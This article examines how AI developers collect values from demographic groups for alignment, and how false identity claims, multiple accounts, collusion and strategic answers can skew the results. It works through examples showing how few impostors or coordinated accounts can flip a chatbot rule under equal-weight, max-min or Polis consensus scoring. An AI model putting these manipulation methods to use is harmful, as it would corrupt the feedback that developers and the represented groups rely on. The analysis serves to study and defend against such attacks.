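# Self-declared identity and manipulation when AI developers gather values from different groups

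## How AI developers gather values from different groups

Preference gathering means collecting rankings, ratings, votes or written rules from people to shape how an AI system behaves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do it, as do university researchers and independent organisations. Many try to hear from people of different countries, religions, ethnic groups and political views, because a chatbot used all over the world has to answer questions on which those people disagree. To know which answers came from which group, organisers mostly rely on self-identification, which means they accept a participant's stated age, ethnicity or religion without outside proof. This allows both error and manipulation. A person may claim to belong to a group when they do not, one operator may run several accounts, and participants may give whatever answers earn the fee or influence the result.

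### From people's answers to a model's behaviour

People's answers reach a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) in two main ways. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like a given response. They then adjust the language model until its responses score well. The second, newer way is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* that most RLHF assumes a single reward model can represent everybody. In practice, this means averaging people's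 preferences, so the result follows the majority.

The other way is through written rules. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, developers write a list of principles (the "constitution"), and an AI model, instead of the human raters used in RLHF, judges responses by those principles. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish such documents. Public input can therefore change a model by changing a rule, without anyone's ratings entering the training data.

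Pluralistic alignment means training or steering AI systems to reflect the differing values of many people and groups, rather than a single average. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three forms of it, using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model with *Overton* pluralism presents the range of positions people defend, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, or keeping things as they are. A *steerable* model faithfully follows a perspective it is given, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as the population does, so if half the residents want expansion, half of its answers favour it.

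For much of this work, developers need answers sorted by group, and Wu and Bodhwani give a numerical example of why. In their example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the population as a whole, where 50% prefer A. Developers can detect the mistake only if they have group labels, and those labels have to be right because no training method can repair a mislabelled group.

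Collecting values typically takes five steps. Organisers recruit participants, record who they are, and ask for their views. They then aggregate the answers, combining them into one ranking, score or list, and use the result to train a model or revise its rules. Organisers can use identity to decide whom to admit, whose answers to compare, and how much each answer counts.

### What real collections asked and what they checked

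Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had members of the public write a constitution for a language model. They recruited 1,002 US adults through PureSpectrum, a survey company, and matched the sample to the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. They did not match on race because they depended on PureSpectrum's tools for tracking demographics. They also required participants to be familiar with generative AI, either from reading news about it or from discussing it with family or friends. A pilot without this requirement had produced poor data.

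Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own. They had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275 by removing repeated, hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible ones. The researchers then picked statements that won agreement across opinion groups until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues do not report, in their description of the recruitment, what, if anything, PureSpectrum did to confirm that participants were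 who they said they were.

PRISM, a dataset of human feedback from late 2023, has much more detailed identity questions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They stated their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, country of birth and country of residence, and could always choose "prefer not to say". They described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list covers how people identify across the world, and the researchers later sorted these descriptions into categories by hand. Then 1,396 of the participants talked with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider.

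A footnote in PRISM shows that a filter built on stored self-descriptions can let in people who don't fit it, without anyone lying. Kirk and colleagues set up 33 studies, each meant for workers from one country. They found that some people in the sample were born or lived in countries with no study of their own, for instance because their details on Prolific were out of date or incorrect. They kept these people in the sample, which was reasonable because the survey asked about country afresh.

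Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform. For each country they also built a subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in all. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country, so annotators may have had a financial incentive to misstate either one. The quality controls were more extensive than in most such projects: a training phase for everyone, attention tests, and human audits of the reasons annotators gave for their choices. These controls checked the quality of the work, so an annotator who had misstated their ethnicity could pass all of them.

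(The same team also ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, recruited by the polling firm YouGov to be nationally representative of the five countries. It is easy to confuse with the dataset, but it served to compare people's preferences with the output of 21 models. English-language responses from those models matched only 41% of the preferences, which is why the annotators saw sets of responses that a model had written to differ in values. People cannot choose an answer that nobody offers them.)

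For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, judged model responses on contested subjects. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and scored criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, a model or a researcher drafted changes to the Spec, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. A false answer would have had to get through all these steps to change a rule. OpenAI reports that participants varied in age, gender, race and education, but it doesn't name a recruitment channel or describe any check on what people declared.

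The same participants produced a second dataset, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). It contains criteria that people rated from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), along with criteria they wrote themselves. Each written-in criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. Language-model classifiers removed entries such as "Yes" or "+1", contradictory demands and irrelevant remarks, which left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. Because this cleaning relies on the text, it would not catch a fluent criterion from someone posing as a member of a group. In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new, participants preferred the response with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria carry over modestly to newcomers. Hitzig and colleagues also caution that their sample is opt-in, meaning that people signed themselves up rather than being drawn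 at random and invited.

Declared identity affected training most directly in the study by Ali and colleagues, who recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. They recorded participants' gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation, and included attention checks. Each participant rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers then trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. Men had rated responses as 18% less toxic than women had, and the resulting models' behavior differed by roughly three to five percentage points on the measures tested. People within a group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and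 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so an unusual rating is poor evidence that someone is not a member of the group they declared.

More recent efforts differ mainly in whom they reach. The Collective Intelligence Project, which also took part in Collective Constitutional AI, runs a recurring survey and discussion. According to its *Global Dialogues*, Prolific supplies the demographic data and participants deliberate for 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, an online discussion platform. Its *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds in 2025 with over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries, and a plan to make the dialogues a standing institution in 2026. Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the results, and Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, describes the answers as ground truth for evaluating models.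 In a related exercise, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives reached over 70% consensus across political groups on what counts as political bias in AI. This finding depends heavily on the participants' political labels, and the organisation describes no check on them.

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited its own users, and an AI interviewer questioned people in 159 countries and 70 languages in December 2025. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) built its dataset from existing survey answers instead of recruiting participants. It used 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, for which trained interviewers had questioned nationally representative samples face to face in 92 countries. Language models turned their answers into about 500,000 invented scenarios, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Face-to-face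 interviews make it hard to take part twice or lie about one's age, though religion and politics presumably still rest on the respondent's word. However, none of these respondents ever saw the responses they supposedly prefer. To test the trained models with people, Agarwal and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific.

### Three assumptions, and how each can fail

Anyone who reports a group's values from such data assumes that each participant is a distinct person who takes part once, belongs to the group they name, and answers sincerely. The evidence for these three assumptions is very uneven. Prolific, which several of these collections depend on, uses an outside identity-verification service to help ensure that each participant is a unique, real person. It also runs more than 110 checks on the quality of responses and on possible use of AI to write them. These measures address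 the first assumption and part of the third. Prolific mentions no check on the religion, ethnicity or politics that people declare. Researchers could not easily check these themselves, because they generally may not ask participants for names, addresses or social media profiles.

Specialists in survey quality similarly overlook whether participants belong to the groups they claim. The Survey Data Quality Lab, whose researchers track quality checks for online surveys, lists only three concerns: whether participants pay attention, whether AI wrote the responses, and whether one person answered through several accounts. The omission hardly matters for most surveys, but it matters a good deal when the purpose is to find out what a particular group wants.

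The ways of manipulating a collection, or of spoiling it without meaning to, follow from these assumptions.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bogus respondent | Someone who answers without trying to be truthful, usually for the reward | A worker picks the first response every time so as to finish sooner |
| Impostor | A real person who falsely claims to belong to a group | A man says he is a woman to get into a study that still needs women |
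| Sybil | One of several identities that the same person or organisation controls and passes off as separate people | A company votes on a proposed rule from forty accounts |
| Collusion | Real, distinct participants agree on their answers or votes to gain more influence than they would have separately | Members of a campaign share a list of statements to vote down |
| Strategic misreporting | A participant gives answers that differ from their real preferences in order to move the result | Someone who slightly prefers cautious responses rates them +10 and all others −10 |

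Sybils violate the first assumption and impostors the second. Bogus respondents and strategic misreporters both violate the third, but misreporters care strongly about the result and bogus respondents do not. An attention check catches people who are not reading, so it will catch some bogus respondents but hardly any misreporters, who read closely. Collusion fits these three assumptions less neatly, because every colluder may be a distinct person and a true member of the group, and may even believe most of what they submit. But colluders' answers are not independent, as the organisers assumed when they treated twenty votes as twenty separate judgments.

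These kinds can also overlap. One operator could run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) through a dozen accounts, give each account a different ethnicity, and let them answer at random for the money. The accounts would be sybils, impostors and bogus respondents at the same time. If the aim were political instead of financial, the same set-up would be strategic misreporting. Participants often know that their answers could have an influence. Huang and colleagues told theirs that the process would produce rules for a chatbot, and Ali and colleagues told theirs that the ratings would help train future models. Informed consent more or less requires telling participants this, but it also gives strategic participants a reason to try to influence the result.

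How much someone can achieve by lying about their identity depends on how the groups are formed. Ali and colleagues sorted people by declared identity, so a false declaration put a person's ratings directly into the wrong group's training data. Collective Constitutional AI used declared age, gender, income and geography to select participants, but formed its opinion groups from their votes. A statistical procedure placed participants who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divided the map into clusters, finding two. An impostor could enter one of these groups only by voting as its members did. However, groups formed this way are harder to interpret. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a pattern that predicts people's choices well need not correspond to any stable value or social group, and a cluster of similar voters cannot by itself show what women, Muslims or Brazilians want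 from an AI system.

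## How much influence a false claim of membership gives

The influence of a false label depends on how organisers turn answers into a result. Suppose that, of 1,000 participants, 700 say they belong to religious group A, 200 to B, 80 to C and 20 to D. They vote on two rules for what a chatbot does when a user wants a joke about a religion. Under *Tell*, the chatbot tells the joke. Under *Ask*, it first asks what the joke is for. Participants may approve of both rules, one or neither.

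| Group | Participants | Approve of *Tell* | Approve of *Ask* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 70% | 45% |
| B | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 80 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 20 | 10% | 50% |

### Four ways to count the same answers

Three common methods average the groups' approval rates and differ only in the weights:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} v_g\,n_g\,a_g(x)$$

Here $N$ is the number of participants, $n_g$ is the number in group $g$, and $a_g(x)$ is the share of that group who approve of option $x$. Organisers multiply each member's answer by the group weight, $v_g$. Ordinary RLHF also averages in this way, even if nobody has chosen any weights. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that each group counts in proportion to the amount of feedback it supplied.

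Under one person, one vote, $v_g = 1$ for everyone. Weighting by population share corrects for an unrepresentative sample by setting $v_g = q_g N/n_g$, where $q_g$ is the group's share of the population. The table below assumes shares of 60%, 20%, 12% and 8%. Equal weight per group gives each of the $G$ groups the same total influence, so $v_g = N/(G\,n_g)$.

| | One person, one vote | Population shares | Equal weight per group |
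|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a member of A | 1 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Weight of a member of B | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight of a member of C | 1 | 1.5 | 3.13 |
| Weight of a member of D | 1 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Score of *Tell* | 63.2% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Score of *Ask* | 46.5% | 47.0% | 48.8% |

Under one person, one vote, a false label doesn't change how much a person counts. It can still get someone into a study that would otherwise turn them away, and it distorts any separate report on group D's views. Extra accounts add influence, and they matter most when opinion is nearly tied. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of two groups, one just over half the population and the other just under. Standard RLHF then puts all its weight on the slightly more popular answer, so a few accounts could completely flip the model's output.

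Whenever a sample has too few members of a group, population weights give extra influence to anyone who falsely claims to belong to it. A member of D now counts nearly five times as much as a member of A. But D's total influence stays at 8% however many people claim to belong, so an impostor mostly takes influence from D's true members. Even if everyone in D approved only of *Ask*, *Tell* would still win.

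With equal group weights, the result reverses and *Ask* wins. Each member of D then counts 35 times as much as a member of A (12.5 against 0.36). Equal weighting is common, though organisers usually achieve it by taking equal numbers from each group instead of multiplying by weights. Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from each group, and for PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues took equal numbers from each country, whatever its size.

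The fourth method, max-min, has no fixed weights. Organisers pick the option that does best in whichever group likes it least:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\,\min_g\,a_g(x)$$

*Ask* wins because its lowest approval rate is 45%, in group A, while the lowest for *Tell* is 10%, in group D. Without the 20 people in group D, *Tell* would win by 50% to 45%, so they decide the outcome for 1,000 people.

Chakraborty and colleagues apply the same idea to training. Their method keeps a separate reward model for each group. At every step, it finds the group for which the language model scores worst and adjusts the language model to raise that group's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A single reward model trained on two groups of equal size predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the other group was ten times larger, accuracy for the first group fell to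 42%. In a later comparison on the ten-to-one data, models trained with this max-min method beat the original model 60% of the time by the minority's standards, against 45% for ordinary RLHF, with no loss for the majority. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators in these larger tests, so the results show that the method can recover a minority's preferences from clean data but give little evidence of how well it works when people lie.

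### How few impostors it takes

Now let some members of A who approve only of *Tell* declare themselves members of D. Under equal group weights, three of them are enough to make *Tell* win. Under max-min it takes nine, because D's true members dislike *Tell* so much. Blocking an option can be easier. Had D's true members split evenly on *Tell*, it would have won under max-min, and three impostors who approved only of *Ask* could have stopped it. (A true member can also exaggerate their dissatisfaction, and theorists have proved that max-min rules can reward this.)

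Small groups are also easy to fill by accident. Let $p$ be the share of participants who really belong to a group and $f$ the share of everyone else who falsely claim to. Out of $N$ participants, $pN$ are true members and $f(1-p)N$ are false ones. If all the true members declare themselves, the false share of the group is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+p}$$

With $p$ and $f$ both at 2%, the false share of D is 0.0196/0.0396, or just under half, because about 20 of the 980 people outside D would join its 20 true members. The same rate of false claims would affect larger groups much less, making up about 19% of C, 7% of B and less than 1% of A. To keep impostors below a tenth of D, organisers would have to hold false claims to about 0.23%, or two people out of 980. This problem is well known to survey researchers who study rare groups.

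The formula underestimates the false share of the declared group when some true members don't declare themselves. PRISM, for example, let participants decline to answer. If half of D's true members declined while the number of false claims stayed the same, about two-thirds of the declared group would be false members.

False members can distort the results without intending to. Suppose the 20 false members of D are careless people with the same mix of opinions as everyone else outside the group. D's approval of *Tell* would then appear to be 37%, although only 10% of true members approve of it. Under equal group weights, *Tell* would win by about 52% to 48%. Max-min would still choose *Ask*, but anyone reading the results would think D only mildly opposed *Tell*.

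### Groups formed from votes

Organisers can avoid declared labels by forming groups from the votes themselves, as Collective Constitutional AI did. It used a measure called group-aware consensus, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, define as a product of agreement rates:

$$C(s)=\prod_{g} P_g(s),\qquad P_g(s)=\frac{1+\text{agree votes in } g}{2+\text{all votes in } g}$$

$P_g(s)$ estimates how likely a random member of cluster $g$ is to agree with statement $s$. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme estimates when there are few votes and set the estimate to one half when there are none. If two clusters each agree at a rate of 0.9, the statement scores 0.81, which is above the effective cut-off of 0.723 in Collective Constitutional AI. If a third cluster agrees at a rate of only 0.1, the score drops to 0.081 and the statement is excluded.

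The size of the third cluster makes no difference. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, presents this as the purpose of the measure, which lets a single small group, united in opposition, keep a statement from scoring well. Only eight disagreements, with no agreements, are needed to put a cluster's estimate at 0.1. Even a third cluster that had never voted on the statement would halve the statement's score, to 0.405.

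Huang and colleagues, however, stopped at a cut-off of 0.723 because they had their 95 ideas by then. The median score was 0.70, so many statements scored close to the cut-off. A new cluster that lowered every score equally would lower the cut-off too, and the same statements would be included. Fake participants can only exclude a statement if they dislike it more than they dislike its competitors.

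They also have to form a cluster. Polis first removes anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes. It then places the remaining participants on a two-dimensional map whose axes follow the largest patterns of variation in their votes. Polis tries dividing this map into two, three, four and five clusters, and checks which number gives the tightest and best-separated ones. It adopts a number only after that number has come out best four times in a row.

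Fake participants therefore need to vote like each other and unlike everybody else on enough statements to stand apart on the map. The number of accounts needed depends on how divided the real participants are. In a Taiwanese conversation about Uber with almost 2,000 participants, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues found that the first axis captured 22% of the variation and the second only 6.2%. A fairly small bloc that voted consistently across many statements could plausibly compete for a second axis that weak.

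Operators can gain influence by writing statements as well as voting on them. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) explains that many similar statements on one issue have an outsized effect on the map, and warns that people could exploit this to entrench divisive issues and suppress new ones. Moderators in Collective Constitutional AI removed duplicates, which prevents much of this. But the Polis paper recommends that moderators stop removing duplicates and remove only abusive statements, because they may silence people whose phrasing is unfamiliar to them. It proposes that the software give similar statements less weight instead.

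An operator's accounts could answer demographic questions truthfully, or not at all, and still form a "group" that organisers treat as a section of the public.

An operator could instead have accounts join the existing clusters. Suppose there are two clusters of 500 people, each agreeing with a statement at a rate of 0.9. About 60 accounts that joined one cluster and disagreed would push the score below the threshold of 0.723. Promoting a statement takes far more accounts. If one cluster agreed at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, the operator would need roughly 770 agreeing accounts in the second cluster to lift the score over that threshold. Group-aware consensus is therefore much better at keeping unpopular ideas out than at protecting popular ones from sabotage.

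Such accounts must vote as a cluster's members do on everything else to pass as members, and this no longer takes much insight. In the 2023 experiments by Small, Vendrov and colleagues, a plain language model saw a participant's earlier votes and predicted whether they would agree with another statement. Its stated confidence almost perfectly matched how often it was right, and in most cases it was at least 90% confident. The team wanted to fill in missing votes, but an operator could use the same kind of prediction to choose convincing votes for a false member.

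Getting many accounts is harder in some collections than in others. Collective Constitutional AI recruited through a paid panel. Ordinary Polis conversations are often much more open, as *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found in 119 of them. Polis counts participants by browser cookie, so one person who clears their cookies may count as several people. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. At that pace, the seven votes needed to enter the clustering take about a minute, so one person could create 20 qualifying participants by hand in under half an hour.

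Gelauff also found that the number of clusters is not very stable. In three-quarters of the conversations, Polis reported two clusters, the fewest it can choose. When he recalculated the clusters from the final votes alone, without the intermediate results that Polis carries forward, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Each additional cluster multiplies a statement's consensus score by another factor below 1, so the score depends partly on such technical choices. Neither number is more correct than the other, and The Computational Democracy Project likewise accepts in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to find the clusters. Since there may be no single true result, it is hard to say that a fake cluster has distorted it.

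There is little direct evidence of such attacks. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations over doubts about the integrity of their votes, which suggests that crude manipulation is rare or that people rarely notice it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* acknowledges several ways to game the system and maintains that many would be trivial to detect in the data, but it withholds the details to avoid helping attackers. It also argues, fairly, that a large turnout from one camp is not gaming. Organisers would probably suspect twenty accounts whose identical votes arrived within an hour, but they could not use the consensus score to tell a real, angry minority from twenty fake accounts that voted like one.

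The best evidence on a related system comes from simulations of Community Notes. This feature of the social network X publishes a user's note on a misleading post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran the actual algorithm on simulated raters and found that a coordinated 5–20% of them could suppress helpful notes of their choosing. The algorithm differs from group-aware consensus, so these percentages don't carry over to Polis. But both systems select for agreement across divides, which a minority can withhold. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) adds that nobody has formally established what such ranking methods guarantee, so organisers have to find out by testing.

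### Why protecting small groups rewards posing as a member

When weights depend on declared groups, an impostor who joins a small group gains the same extra influence that protects its real members. Under equal group weights, one person who moves from A to D becomes about 33 times as influential, rather than 35 times, because the move brings D to 21 members. If 20 people move, their combined share of all influence rises from less than a hundredth to an eighth, and D's true members lose half of the influence that organisers had set aside for them.

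The reward for falsely claiming membership disappears only if everyone counts the same, and then a group of 20 has almost no influence. Organisers can reduce the reward by merging small groups. If they combined C and D into one group of 100, its members would count 7 times as much as members of A instead of 35 times. But C's 80 members would outnumber D's 20, so the merged group would approve of *Tell* at 42%, and *Tell* would win under equal group weights despite D's objection.

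As a compromise, Kim and colleagues propose a method that infers what share of people rank each answer first, gives each of these groups influence roughly in proportion to its share, and limits how much any one group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The method needs no declared labels, so participants have none to fake. But it calculates the shares from the people who took part, so an operator with extra accounts can still make a group look larger than it is.

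## Who makes false identity claims, and why

Most people who lie about belonging to a group do it to get into a paid survey, and have probably never heard of group weights. Others lie as a joke, and a few do it to influence a decision. The evidence comes mainly from opinion polls, health surveys and public consultations, because AI developers have published little about whether their participants belonged to the groups they claimed.

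### Claims made for money

Opt-in polls pay very little per survey. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* reports that a short YouGov survey earns 500 to 1,000 points and that 25,000 points buy a $15 gift card, which makes each survey worth 30 to 60 cents. Anyone who wants to earn a useful amount has to complete a lot of surveys, and many of them begin with questions that turn away people outside the group the researchers want. This rewards people for guessing the wanted answer, since a truthful one may earn them nothing.

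The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has measured bogus responses to online polls several times. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) analysed 62,639 interviews from six sources. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, repeatedly gave answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. By this definition, 7% of respondents were bogus on a crowdsourcing site, 4% to 6% in three opt-in samples, and 1% in two panels recruited from random home addresses.

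Of the bogus respondents, 30% said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. On the crowdsourcing site, removing the bogus respondents lowered President Trump's measured approval from 44% to 26% among Hispanic respondents, but only from 37% to 34% among non-Hispanic white respondents. Overall approval fell by four points, so a researcher who checked only that figure would have missed the much larger error among Hispanic respondents.

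In February 2022, Pew asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a class of nuclear submarine. Hardly any Americans are. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 24% of those who claimed to be Hispanic said yes, compared with 2% of the others. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes. The survey was small. Kennedy's 2022 lecture *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, which evidently describes the same test, gives the sample as 569 interviews. If a sixth of these people said they were Hispanic, the 24% is just over 20 people. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but the gap is far too wide to be chance.

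Mercer and Lau (2023) found the same pattern in a much larger study, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, which used 29,937 interviews from 2021, about half from opt-in samples and half from randomly recruited panels. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults answered "yes" to at least ten of 16 yes/no questions on unrelated subjects, as did 15% of those aged 18 to 29 and 19% of those who said they were Hispanic. In the randomly recruited panels, the figure was 1% or 2% for each group. Between 16% and 19% of the opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic also said they had received at least three of four government benefits in the past year, a combination that applies to no more than 0.2% of any group in the study.

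Pew's researchers offer several explanations for why bogus respondents in online opt-in polls claim to be young or Hispanic. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* suggests that claiming to be either opens up more surveys, because researchers are especially keen to find young and Hispanic respondents. Kennedy, Mercer and Lau (2024), replying to critics in *Authors’ response to comments*, call it a "reasonably strong hypothesis" that bogus respondents say yes to everything because they hope to qualify for future paid work. Surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes/no question, so someone who ticks "yes" throughout will claim to be Hispanic without planning to. Convenience may explain the false ages. The menu of birth years in the 2021 survey started with the most recent, so it took less scrolling to pretend to be 25 than to pretend to be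 70.

None of these studies can distinguish between the explanations, and Mercer and Lau call their own conclusions speculative. Knowing which applies would be useful because organisers can easily replace a yes/no question with a list, but a list won't stop someone who knows which group the organisers want from falsely claiming to belong to it.

Mercer and Lau also warn against concluding that people who really are young or Hispanic lie more. People who answer falsely about everything else probably answer falsely about their age and ethnicity too, and real members of those groups then get the blame. In December 2023 an opt-in poll by YouGov and *The Economist* reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% of under-30s agreed, the same as in every other age group. Undark reports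 that YouGov investigated its poll and found that staff had relaxed the quality checks for under-30s because they needed more respondents of that age. About half of the young respondents should not have been in the sample. Organisers of AI collections who struggle to fill a small group face the same temptation to relax their checks.

### Experiments on lying to qualify

Pew had to infer false identities from implausible answers, but Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, compared what the same people said with and without a reason to lie. They first asked 1,108 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, about themselves in surveys that excluded no one because of their answers. Later they invited the same workers to paid studies restricted to particular kinds of people, such as kayak owners or women.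 They counted workers as impostors if they changed their answer to qualify.

| Requirement | Workers who qualified when they had no reason to lie | Impostors among those paid | Entry rate of unqualified workers, relative to qualified ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | 74% |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | 57% |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 37% |
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 11% |
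| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 27% |
| Female | 49% | 25% | 32% |

The first two columns of figures come from the experiments. The last follows from rearranging the earlier formula for the false share of a group. If $p$ is the share of workers who qualify and $s$ the share of impostors among those who got in, the relative entry rate is

$$f=\frac{s\,p}{(1-s)(1-p)}$$

Men got into the study for women about a third as often as women did, and the ratio was similar for people without kayaks in the kayak study. But impostors made up a quarter of the study for women and more than four-fifths of the kayak study, because half of the workers were women and few owned kayaks. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) also found that impostors can supply a large share of the responses when researchers recruit rare groups, even though most people answer honestly when first asked.

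Wessling and colleagues also repeated four of the studies without the entry requirement. In these versions, nobody changed their age or gender, and only 4% changed their answer about kayaks or a Catholic upbringing, so honest mistakes explain very little of the inconsistency. Fewer people lied about age than about pets, possibly because pet ownership is harder to disprove.

How impostors answer matters just as much to anyone collecting values. In the study for women, participants chose between phone cases. Men posing as women liked pink cases more than the women did, although men who were not pretending strongly disliked them. The impostors seem to have answered as they imagined a woman would, but there were just 35 of them, so this result is only suggestive. By contrast, in the study for people raised Catholic, impostors agreed less than real Catholics with a statement by the Pope and may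 simply have given their own opinions. An AI developer could therefore get a caricature of a group from some impostors and the views of outsiders from others, and could not predict in which direction they would skew the results.

This behavior extends beyond seasoned survey-takers. Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, tested 2,275 adults from a randomly recruited national panel, the kind in which Pew found almost no bogus respondents. They asked everyone whether they had been vaccinated against flu in the past six months. In the control group, where the answer did not affect payment, 52.2% said yes. When only vaccinated people could earn $5, 63.1% said yes. Dividing the 10.9-point difference by the 47.8% who were presumably unvaccinated gives an estimate that about 23% of ineligible people lied.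 Across six versions of the experiment, the estimates ranged from 10.5% to 22.8%.

Offering $20 instead of $5 did not increase lying, so paying participants fairly probably does not attract more impostors, at least within this range. People are tempted to lie when the payment depends on their answer. The liars also did little visible harm to the rest of the data, since average attitudes to vaccines hardly differed from those in the control group. But a recent flu jab is a small thing to lie about, so these rates may not hold for religion or ethnicity.

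Rare identities attract the worst fraud on record. Bell and Gift (2022), in *Fraud in Online Surveys*, hired a well-known market research firm to find current and former members of the US Army, who had to answer a question about saluting and then describe their careers. They judged 81.8% of the respondents invalid. Of all respondents, 43.3% got the saluting question wrong, and another 35.5% passed it but described careers that law or army rules made impossible. The share who passed the question but described an impossible career jumped from 15.4% one day to 65.9% the next, possibly because the answer had spread. The same stories also recurred in waves, at least 73 times in all, so some respondents were probably the same person answering more than once.

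In a similar case, 9,321 people filled in an online eligibility form for a 2026 trial and 2,637 met the criteria, but the team could verify only 251 as legitimate and unique (UC Riverside, 2026). Some of the other 2,386 may have been legitimate, because verification procedures also reject real people.

### False locations in AI training work

Companies that hire people to train AI models pay much more than polls do, and often pay more in rich countries than in poor ones. This makes an account in a higher-paying country valuable. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market for accounts with Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI. Outlier asks new workers for a local phone number, photo identification and tax details. A resident of Spain or Canada can supply these honestly, then hand the account over to someone abroad and split the pay. The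 person abroad connects through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home in the account's country.

AlgorithmWatch's reporters went undercover in the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where this trade takes place. A man in Nairobi showed them evidence that he had worked on an Italian account, and another Kenyan worker said that the owner of his Canadian account paid him half of the earnings. A third said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Some offers are scams, as when one seller asked $70 for a European account, then demanded more money and never delivered. Most of the evidence is what traders told the reporters, so it is hard to estimate how many accounts have been traded. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts, but verification at sign-up cannot show who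 uses an account later.

The groups also offered accounts on Prolific, which supplied participants for PRISM and several other projects that collected people's values. Nobody has shown that anyone used a traded account to take part in these projects.

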